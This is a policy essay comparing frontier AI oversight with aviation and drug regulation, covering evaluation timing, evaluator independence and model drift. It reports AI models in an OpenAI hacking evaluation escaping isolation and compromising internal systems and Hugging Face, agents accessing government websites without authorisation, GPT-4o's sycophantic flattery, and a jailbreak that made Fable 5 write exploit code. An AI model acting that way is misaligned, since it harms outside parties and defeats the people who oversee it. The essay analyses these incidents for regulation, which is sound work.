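The White House announced that the framework was ready by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* described a later letter in which the administration declined to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit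 that had sued for them, despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September. Days after the June order, officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because developers could tune their models to a published hacking test and attackers might learn from it. But an authority can publish its requirements while keeping the test questions secret. *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, contrasts the classified American threshold with the European Union's public criteria for classifying AI by risk.

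More than a dozen companies went to the White House on 4 August to review the framework. Officials told them that, at least for now, it would not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download. This account comes from *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The exemption is odd from a safety point of view, since a developer cannot recall these models after a mistake.

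In the same report, Georgetown University analyst Jessica Ji called the arrangement "soft compliance" and said companies cannot really refuse once the White House sees a model as a security risk. In late June, at the government's request, OpenAI had limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners, whom officials approved one by one. Anthropic's earlier experience had been harsher.

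### Why Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two products built on the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of organisations for defensive cybersecurity work.

Three days later, the US government sent Anthropic an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model, wherever they were. The directive cited national security but gave no details of the concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality right away, so it shut off both models for everyone.

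Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest first-hand explanation. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified weaknesses in software and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic repeated the work with other models. Several less capable ones found the same weaknesses, and every model it tried, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

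Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that the problem was small. The government also reasonably worried that a minor bypass might lead to a serious one. The comparison with weaker models does not fully resolve that worry, because by Anthropic's own description, Mythos 5 was better than any other model at finding and exploiting software weaknesses, and only the safeguards kept those abilities from Fable 5's users. Anthropic replied that nobody had found a *universal jailbreak*, a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, and that the Amazon method had exposed only routine defensive work.

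Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. It stopped the reported method more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocked more harmless programming requests than before. CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned the next day.

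The Commerce Department gave somewhat different grounds for lifting the controls. In its letter, it cited a new assessment of the risk that the wrong people would get the models, and promises by Anthropic to look for security risks, work with the government on release procedures and report malicious use. The department reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke those promises or circumstances changed (Cyber Security News, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also mentioned a promise to help develop standards for future models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

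Anthropic had worked with the government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations for weeks before the launch, and together they had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. But they had no agreed standard for how serious a bypass had to be before the government should act. When the FAA grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, it at least named its evidence: wreckage from the Ethiopian crash and refined satellite tracking of the flight.

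Anthropic has since begun drafting such a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to obtain. Aviation regulators similarly grade failures from minor to catastrophic, but they also set a maximum acceptable frequency for each class. The AI draft has no such limits yet, so it could help a government describe a bypass but would not settle whether the model should stay on sale.

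In its June statement, Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a clear process set out in law. Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators complained that companies needed transparent rules instead of White House instructions that kept changing. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported similar criticism of the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy.

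### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, but none had become law. According to "The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ most in when the regulator would get involved.

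Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. It is the closest of the three to a type certificate, because the developer would have to wait for a decision even if nobody had found a problem.

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it as a separate bill on 23 July, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. That version would have required large developers to undergo independent audits and publish reports on their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Trahan's revised version would let the government block a model but would set no binding federal safety standards. Without those standards, a developer would have less idea in advance of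 what could get its model blocked.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies, where they could see a model long before it was finished. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm outsiders, and it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of these measures would take 18 months to start, and several generations of models could appear in that time.

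In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions. A regulator can use both permanent inspectors and approval before release. Aviation combines official tests with designees who work inside the manufacturer.

The three December proposals also differ from earlier drafts on *preemption*, the power of federal law to override state law. None of them would override stronger state laws. The Great American AI Act would have blocked, for three years, state laws aimed specifically at developing AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A September draft by Senate negotiators combined the power to block unsafe models with a broader override of state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

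Any approval requirement depends on having enough examiners. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis of one proposed framework, warned that a barrier to release would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models. If five developers each released six models a year and each examination took 30 days, CAISI would have 900 days of examinations a year and would need at least three teams working almost without a break. If several companies finished models in the same month, as rivals often do, CAISI would have to delay some of the models or rush its examinations.

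### Europe, California, Britain and China

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Act presumes that a model poses *systemic risk* if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that the model will reach it, so the Commission may hear about a model during training. The developer must then evaluate the model and reduce the risks it finds. The evaluation must include trying to make the model misbehave. The developer must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

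The Commission's AI Office can demand documents. If those are not enough, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. The Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model, so these powers are more like the FAA's power to ground an aircraft than like certification.

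A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. A company that signs its safety chapter writes a framework describing the risks it will assess and the level of risk it will accept. It sends the AI Office a report on each new model by the time of release, or in some cases up to 15 business days afterwards. It must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025 but is still subject to the Act.

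California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and, by the time they release each new model, a report on it that includes how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. These summaries give California some information about what happens before release, which most other arrangements don't provide. But the state has no power to test or block a model, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

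CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around safety frameworks of this kind. Like a certification basis, these frameworks commit the developer to something before release, but the FAA sets the certification basis, while AI developers write their own. Under SB 53, a large developer can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. With the same freedom, an aircraft manufacturer could lower its required safety margin after a bad flight test.

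The UK AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023 and funded by the public, tests models before release by agreement with their developers. It has no legal power to stop a release. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart published joint pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The tests covered skills in biology, hacking and software development, and the institutes cautioned that they had worked with limited time and resources.

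Since 2023, China has required companies to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. A 2024 technical document set numerical pass marks for the assessment. For example, a company had to test its service on at least 1,000 questions drawn from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90 percent of the answers had to be acceptable. This looks more like a certification basis than anything in the American or British arrangements. But it mainly governs what content a service may produce, including about politics, and the government can define that by decree. Nobody can yet set a similar pass mark for whether a model is too good at hacking.

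| Arrangement | When officials see the product | What they may examine | Who pays | Power to stop release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA type certification | From early design; their own flights come late | Compliance with the certification basis | Manufacturer for its tests and aircraft; taxpayers for FAA staff | Yes |
| CAISI agreements | Before and after release | Dangerous abilities and safeguards | Government; developers supply access | No |
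| Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model, or earlier if the developer asks | Hacking ability | Government; Anthropic has promised staff and computing power | Not under the order; export controls are separate |
| EU AI Act | Notice can come during training; report around release | Compliance and systemic risks | Developer for its evaluations; Commission for its own | Can restrict or withdraw a model, but approval is not required |
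| California SB 53 | Published report at release; summaries on internal use | Documents only | Developer | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Before release, by agreement | Dangerous abilities and safeguards | Government | No |
| Chinese registration | Before public launch | Mainly the content of answers | Developer for its assessment | Yes |

### How long testers have had

OpenAI spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. By April 2025, some testers had less than a week with its o3 model, according to "OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time" (Criddle, 2025) in the Financial Times. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were found only after two months. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, had about three weeks with o3. Anthropic said testers of Fable 5 had "weeks" in 2026 but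 did not publish how long each organisation had.

These figures cover different testers and different kinds of access, so they don't show a steady decline. An outside group may get a nearly finished version for a week after the developer's own staff have tested earlier versions for months. No American or British law guarantees the outside group a minimum period, and the 30 days in the American order are a maximum.

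For comparison, Boeing applied for the 737 MAX's certificate in January 2012, first flew the aircraft in January 2016 and received the certificate in March 2017. The FAA spent only a small part of those five years on its own test flights and had the rest to settle requirements and read evidence. An AI tester with three weeks has to learn what the model is, decide what to test, run the tests and explain the results. Running automated tests on thousands of copies of the model at once shortens only the testing itself, and it does little to speed up a study of whether the model helps untrained people do dangerous laboratory work.

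In June, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to assign technical staff to help the evaluators. These commitments could save weeks of preparation, but they also make the evaluators more dependent on the developer's explanation of how its model works, as the FAA depended on Boeing's explanation of MCAS.

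### Who should choose and pay the evaluators?

Developers usually choose which private organisations may test an unreleased model, and often pay them. An evaluator that expects to work for the same company again has a reason to soften a bad report. Refusing payment removes only part of this incentive. METR does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has used free access and computing credits from them. A developer can also decline to invite it back.

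Even the appearance of dependence on a developer can reduce trust in a test, as happened with FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems made by the research group Epoch AI. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a record score on it. Epoch disclosed only after the announcement that OpenAI had paid for the test and had access to most of the problems and answers. Epoch had withheld some problems from OpenAI to check whether this access gave it an advantage, but critics already trusted the score less.

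Under a *funding clearinghouse*, developers would pay for testing through a common fund, and an independent body would choose who tested each model. The best evidence for this idea comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had chosen and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) found that these auditors reported 7 percent of plants as exceeding the limit for airborne particles, when 59 percent actually did.

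In their experiment, some factories instead had auditors who were assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and the auditors later earned bonuses for accuracy. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the central fund achieved by itself. The inspectors could check the auditors by measuring the same chimney again, but an AI clearinghouse would find it harder to tell an honest evaluator who missed a danger from one who had not looked hard.

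A clearinghouse would also have to find evaluators with the right skills and trust them with unreleased models. If it assigned them at random, a biology specialist might get a model whose main danger was hacking, but if it chose them by judgement, companies would lobby the people choosing. American financial regulators faced a similar question after the 2008 crisis, when Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study a system for assigning credit-rating agencies to certain securities, because issuers chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities. The commission reported in 2012 but never adopted such a system.

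The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes adding independent assessors to the classified tests, arguing that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The Defense Department would appoint some of the research centres it already funds, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and federal agencies would keep the final decision. These centres have secure buildings and qualified staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, which keeps them financially independent of AI developers, but the Defense Department, which they do depend on, is itself a customer for AI models. The extra step would also take up some of the 30 days.

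A government can instead fund a public regulator by charging the industry. The FDA gets about two-thirds of its budget for human drugs from fees, and charges more than $4 million to review a typical new drug. EASA also charges applicants for certification, while the FAA relies mainly on public money. Fees let a regulator hire more examiners as applications increase, but companies expect something in return. The American drug industry got target dates for decisions, and Carpenter and colleagues linked approvals made just before those dates to later safety problems.

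Google has proposed an industry-backed body, under federal oversight, to verify voluntary safety audits, as 高 reported. Such a body could pay enough to attract people who would otherwise work for developers. But the companies it examined would fund it, and could leave if the audits stayed voluntary. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act prefer competition. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom called for a market of independent verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes. Competition could produce better tests, but developers might choose the most lenient verifier, as the factories in Gujarat apparently did, unless verifiers stood to lose more from a wrong verdict than from losing a customer.

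A market also needs enough customers. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers, and suggests that at this scale government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from nothing. But a public regulator funded equally by those five would lose a fifth of its income if one of them stopped making frontier models.

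## Is it safe for the regulator to wait until a model is finished?

A regulator can safely leave its own tests until late only if development endangers few people outside the project. Flight testing mostly meets this condition. In April 2011 a Gulfstream G650 business jet crashed during take-off tests at Roswell, New Mexico, because a wing stalled near the ground at a lower angle than Gulfstream's engineers had predicted. The two pilots and two flight test engineers died, but nobody outside the project was hurt. Gulfstream corrected the take-off speeds before the FAA certified the aircraft the next year.

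### Permission to experiment

The FAA regulates prototype flights to protect outsiders. A prototype has no type certificate, so it normally needs an *experimental airworthiness certificate* before it flies. For research flying, the company tells the FAA the purpose of the experiment, roughly how many flights it will take and where they will be. The FAA can inspect the aircraft and ask for any other information it needs to protect the public.

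The certificate limits where and how the company may fly the aircraft. The aircraft must stay in an assigned area until the company has shown that it is controllable at all its normal speeds and has no hazardous operating characteristics. Except when taking off and landing, it must normally keep away from densely populated areas. The company may not carry passengers or cargo for payment, or use the aircraft for any purpose other than the one on the certificate, so it can't haul even its own freight in a prototype. At this stage the FAA needs to know who would get hurt if the design turned out to be bad, not whether the design will ever be fit for airline passengers.

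Drug trials expose more people, and the United States learned from thalidomide that a check before sale does not protect them. In the early 1960s, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept the drug from being approved for sale by repeatedly asking for better evidence. But the American company that wanted to sell it had already sent it to more than 1,000 doctors for trial use, and they gave it to about 20,000 patients. *Certified Safe* reports that 17 children in the United States were born with defects caused by the drug.

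Congress tightened the law in 1962. Before a company first gives a new drug to people, it must now file an *investigational new drug application* containing animal test results, manufacturing details and a plan for the trial. The FDA then has 30 days to stop the trial with a *clinical hold*. If it does nothing, the trial can begin, so an overworked reviewer can let a bad trial through by not getting to it in time. An ethics committee must also approve the plan.

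Even a careful review can miss a danger. In 2006 six volunteers in London took a new antibody, TGN1412, in a trial that the British regulator had authorised. The dose was 500 times smaller than one that had been safe in monkeys, but all six men suffered organ failure, though they survived. They had received the drug within minutes of one another. Researchers now usually give a risky new drug to one volunteer and wait before treating the next, so that fewer people are exposed to a harm nobody predicted.

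### What can go wrong before a model's release

OpenAI's rules treat some unfinished models as dangerous. Its *Preparedness Framework*, published in 2025, requires a model with "High" capability to have adequate safeguards before release. If a model reaches the "Critical" level during development, it needs safeguards then, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

OpenAI first placed a model, Astra, at the higher level on 1 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. By OpenAI's own standard, a regulator that first examined Astra just before its release would have done so too late. But OpenAI still judges its own compliance. A group of its leaders recommends the safeguards, and senior management can reject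 the recommendation.

A model that a developer's staff use before release needs access to code, computers and experiments to be useful, so if it exceeds its instructions it can do damage inside the company and sometimes outside it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks are "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists two separate gaps in regulation: control of training and internal use, and safety evidence before release. A government could require safety evidence before release and still leave training and internal use unregulated.

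Testing a model can also be dangerous. To find out how well a model can hack, evaluators relax some of the safeguards that normally stop it. During one such evaluation at OpenAI, models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. A government laboratory running the same evaluation would face the same danger, so even an official test of a finished model needs strong containment.

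OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. During the pause, Beaumont (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, that the company had disclosed cases of AI agents exceeding their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation.

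During those same days, OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. A check before release can therefore work, at least when the developer is willing to act on it. But it could not have prevented the trouble with the research model, which had not reached the release stage.

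OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be *safety cases*, reasoned arguments from evidence that a risk is acceptable. The company admits it cannot yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, and it may prefer rules it has helped to write. Still, a leading developer now accepts that someone should check a model's safety before it is finished.

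Theft is a separate danger, because a model that behaves perfectly can still be worth stealing. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly got into Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model through access the company had given a contractor. This was on the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. A company can at least cut off intruders who use its model without copying the weights.

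In *After Mythos*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimates that Chinese AI is roughly seven to eight months behind the American frontier. A Chinese thief who took the weights of an unreleased American model could close that gap at once. The institute wants the National Security Agency to offer developers and data centres help in detecting threats. This protection has to be in place as soon as a model's weights are worth stealing.

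An aviation authority can wait because a flight test accident rarely damages the property of a stranger hundreds of miles away. This is already not true of some frontier models. These incidents affected Hugging Face and the owners of the government websites, who had no part in OpenAI's development work. The damage so far has been limited and none of the incidents did harm on the scale of an airliner crash. Some of the evidence also comes from companies describing their own mistakes.

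### A licence before training

*Certified Safe* proposes involving a regulator at each stage of development. The regulator would be a Federal AI Administration inside the Department of Energy, with a board of agency officials and independent experts for each large project. The table lists the proposed decisions.

| Stage | What the developer submits | Who decides | What happens if the answer is no |
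|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | An estimate of the computing power for training | The agency, using a threshold of 10²⁶ operations | Smaller projects leave the scheme, unless they have unusual features |
| Before training | The design, data and schedule; forecasts of the model's abilities; safety measures; data-centre security | The board | Training cannot begin |
| End of training | The finished model, the certification basis and a test plan | The agency and board | The project cannot move on to the tests for approval |
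| Before deployment | Test results and arguments that the model meets each requirement | The board | The developer supplies more evidence, changes the model or accepts narrower uses |
| After deployment | Reports of incidents and notice of further training | The agency | It can fine the developer, or suspend or revoke the certificate |

The permission to train depends heavily on forecasts. At agreed points, the developer saves a copy of the unfinished model, tests it and compares the results with its predictions. Suppose the developer predicted that a third of the way through training, the model would solve 40 to 50 percent of a set of hacking problems, and it solves 65 percent. The developer must then revise its later forecasts. If the new forecasts are much higher, the developer must tighten security, and the board can halt training if it would not have authorised the run based on them.

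The scheme gives developers a reason to forecast honestly, because predicting too much means paying for unneeded protection and predicting too little risks an expensive pause. But it allows wide margins of error for novel models, where a good forecast would be most useful. An experimental aircraft certificate requires much less prediction. A similar AI permit could focus on what the model can access, who may use it, how the developer will monitor it and how quickly someone can shut it down.

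After training, the regulator would repeat a representative sample of the developer's tests, preferably without revealing in advance which ones. It would have full access to the model, including the weights, and could add tests of its own. If the developer retrained the model to correct a failure, the developer would have to repeat a large sample of its earlier tests. It could often save time by instead asking for permission to deploy the same model for fewer purposes.

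Internal use would count as deployment, and any use the certificate did not list would be illegal. The rule would cover a company that never releases its most dangerous model but uses it every day. But it would be hard to enforce, because an engineer who asks an uncertified model to fix a program might be testing the model or might just want the program fixed, and the records could look much the same.

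The computing threshold could also miss dangerous models. *Certified Safe* notes that a model with 7 billion weights in late 2023 outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. A developer that keeps using computing more efficiently could build models more capable than any before them without ever entering the scheme. The agency could bring in smaller models with novel designs, but only if it knew about them.

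Under the proposal, a regulator could at first require approval only before release, then also require permission to train once models became more attractive to thieves. That concession was reasonable in 2024, but it is harder to defend after the incidents of 2026, some of which involved models that nobody had released or stolen.

### Examiners inside the company

A government could also send its own staff to watch development. An unsigned policy document, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), proposes a permanent team of federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. The team would have full access to the buildings and the models, and would check during development whether each model's safeguards matched its danger. It would deal only with national security, and the company would still decide how to run its business and how its models answer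 ordinary questions.

The framework draws on the supervision of defense contractors, large banks and nuclear power plants. The Pentagon stations staff of the Defense Contract Management Agency in contractors' plants instead of waiting for a weapon to fail. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every operating American nuclear plant, where they can enter the control room and read the maintenance records without waiting for the owner to send a report.

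These comparisons support stationing inspectors permanently more strongly than they support any particular test. A nuclear inspector can check a plant against its licence, and a Pentagon inspector can check work against a contract and drawings. An AI examiner would need a similar standard, so the framework begins with a public scale of hazard levels, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards for each level. Federal agencies and national laboratories would have six months to publish the scale.

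Resident examiners could learn things that a late tester would probably never hear about, such as an alarming test the company decided not to repeat, or a safeguard that engineers turned off because it slowed them down. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other organisations in telling Senate leaders that AI companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models (ARI, 2026). The groups wanted independent examination to be mandatory before both internal and external deployment. They were campaigning for stricter laws, but outsiders do depend on a company's own account of what happened inside it.

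The idea has some political support, including in the SAFE AI Act draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) also reports that the SI Force, a White House body, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. These auditors could start sooner than a new federal workforce, but they would need to please the developers that hire them.

On-site examiners are of little use if what they learn doesn't reach the rest of the regulator. When Boeing strengthened MCAS, news of the change didn't spread adequately within the FAA. AI examiners would need a duty to report important changes to the people deciding on approval, and those people would need time to read the reports.

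### Would early involvement do more harm than good?

Examiners who spend years with a company may come to see its problems the way its managers do. In banking, for example, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision in 2009, and he found its staff too deferential to the institutions they supervised. Three years later, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on derivatives traded from its London office, although dozens of federal examiners worked at JPMorgan in New York.

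Regulators can reduce this danger by moving examiners to a different company every few years, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with its inspectors, and by giving the final decision to a separate team that has never worked at the company. Neither measure would have put an examiner at the London desk that made the trades, but withdrawing the examiners would hardly have made the trades easier to find.

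Expertise is scarcer in AI than in banking. If five developers each needed ten resident examiners, the government would have to find 50 specialists, slightly more than the entire staff of the FAA office that supervised Boeing's unit. AI companies can pay such people several times a government salary. *Certified Safe* argues that only a few models would be large enough to need close scrutiny, so the government could concentrate its experts on those. This works as long as the threshold includes the models that need scrutiny and excludes the rest. If cheaper training brought 20 more companies into the scheme, the same 50 people would have to cover five times as many developers.

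Resident inspectors might at least use scarce experts more efficiently than a late examination does. They would already know how the model worked and which of the company's tests to distrust, whereas a new team has to spend part of its few weeks finding out. Much of the early work also takes less specialized expertise than evaluating a frontier model. For example, an ordinary security specialist can check who has access to the weights and whether the emergency shutdown works.

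Companies have good reason to worry about their secrets. *Certified Safe* points out that the FAA receives valuable design data under strict confidentiality rules, and that aircraft designs are not regularly stolen. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a thief who steals model weights has the finished product, whereas one who steals aircraft drawings still has to build a factory. Examiners should therefore work on the developer's own computers where possible, instead of taking copies to government offices. They would still learn about training methods valuable to rivals, so the government would need to restrict which jobs they could take next.

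The cost of delay depends on whether the computers sit idle. If a developer's data centre costs $3 million a day and stands idle during a 30-day review before training, the delay would cost $90 million. A developer that applied while still training its previous model might lose almost nothing. *Certified Safe* proposes saving more time by agreeing the test plan during training and reading results as they come in. But developers change their plans often, and a rule that required a new 30-day review for every change would soon cancel out the time saved. The delays would hurt small companies most, and foreign rivals outside the scheme would not have to wait.

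An approval system like the FAA's may also be a poor match for AI. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has spent much of his career studying the FDA, and Carson Ezell found several places where the fit is weak in *An FDA for AI?* (2024).

A drug regulator knows what it is approving, such as a pill containing a particular dose of a particular chemical. With AI, it is unclear whether the product is the weights, the model with its tools, or the service a customer uses. *Certified Safe* treats the model itself as the product, which makes the scheme simpler but leaves out dangers that arise when someone connects the model to something new. Several companies may also share the work of training, adapting and selling the model, and a licence held by the first gives the regulator little control over the others.

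Carpenter and Ezell also doubt that anyone can list the possible harms of frontier AI, let alone put probabilities on them. A trial can estimate how often a drug damages the liver because doctors know to check for it. A bad drug mainly hurts the patients who take it, but harm from an AI system may spread to people who never used it. These differences are reasons to rely less on a small trial and to contain the model before the trial starts.

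This uncertainty weakens some early controls more than others. A board would often be guessing if it had to forecast a model's abilities before training, but it could check today whether the model could reach the internet, whether anyone could copy the weights and who could stop the run. Carpenter and Ezell also leave open the possibility of a full approval scheme. They expect that better evaluations and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of the difficulties.

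## Does an AI model behave the same from one evaluation to the next?

A model's weights do not wear out, so a copy will still match the original after ten years. Two airliners of the same design may fly slightly differently by then, because engines lose thrust with use and repairs add weight and drag. An evaluator can check that the weights are unchanged with a *hash*, a short code that a computer calculates from the file. Changing a single number in the weights would almost certainly change the hash.

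Customers use the whole deployed system, not only the model's weights. The answer they get depends partly on chance, on which of many servers runs the model, and on the software around it. An evaluation measures the weights together with whatever part of this system the evaluator used, so the result can change even if the weights don't. Developers also change the weights, often without changing the product's name.

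Much of this variation is harmless, but it matters to a regulator when a model that passes one day would have failed the next, or when the test results no longer describe what customers get.

### Updates under the same name

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, noted that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch.

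OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, such as users' ratings of single answers. Before the release, its automated evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked the update, though some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. None of the tests used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. An authority that approved GPT-4o on 24 April would have approved a version that was replaced within days, and it could not have identified the problem with the new one by repeating OpenAI's tests.

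Outside researchers usually reach a model through an *API*, a connection that lets their own programs send it requests. Some model names refer to one fixed version, while others refer to whichever version is newest. In October 2025, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues tested the model then available as "gpt-5-chat-latest", a name that refers to the newest version, for *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). In each conversation, another AI model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas for 20 turns. Graders looked for good responses, such as pushing back, and bad ones, such as reinforcing a delusion.

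The researchers compared their October results with those an earlier project got in August from the same 14 opening prompts. In August the model had shown roughly ten times as much bad behaviour as good. In October it showed roughly ten times as much good behaviour as bad. GPT-4o's results hardly changed between the two dates, so a difference in procedure is less likely to explain the reversal. But 14 conversations is a small sample, and the researchers did not run the August tests themselves.

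An older dispute shows how hard such changes are to interpret. In *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March version answered 98 percent correctly and the June version 2 percent. Many people concluded that GPT-4 had become stupid.

Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. They tried 500 numbers that were not prime and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime". Neither version did the divisions needed to check. In a coding test, the June version had lost marks for adding text around its code, whether or not the code was correct. They concluded that the model's behaviour had changed, but that nobody had shown it had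 lost any ability.

Chen and colleagues then revised their test to include both kinds of number. The March version still did better, answering 84 percent correctly against the June version's 51 percent. One reason may be that the June version had mostly stopped writing out its steps, since the average answer shrank from 638 characters in March to four in June. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was very difficult to tell in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

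Knowing that a model's behaviour changed, and not its ability, doesn't much help a company whose software stopped working in June. The difference also creates a problem for a safety authority, because a model that stops producing dangerous instructions after an update may still be able to produce them, and a later update or a cleverly worded request could bring them back.

### Random choices and rounding

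A language model produces text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and software turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is a setting called the *temperature*. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. Suppose only two tokens are plausible, with scores of 2 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the software picks the favourite 88 percent of the time. At 0.5 it does so 98 percent of the time, and as the temperature approaches zero it always does.

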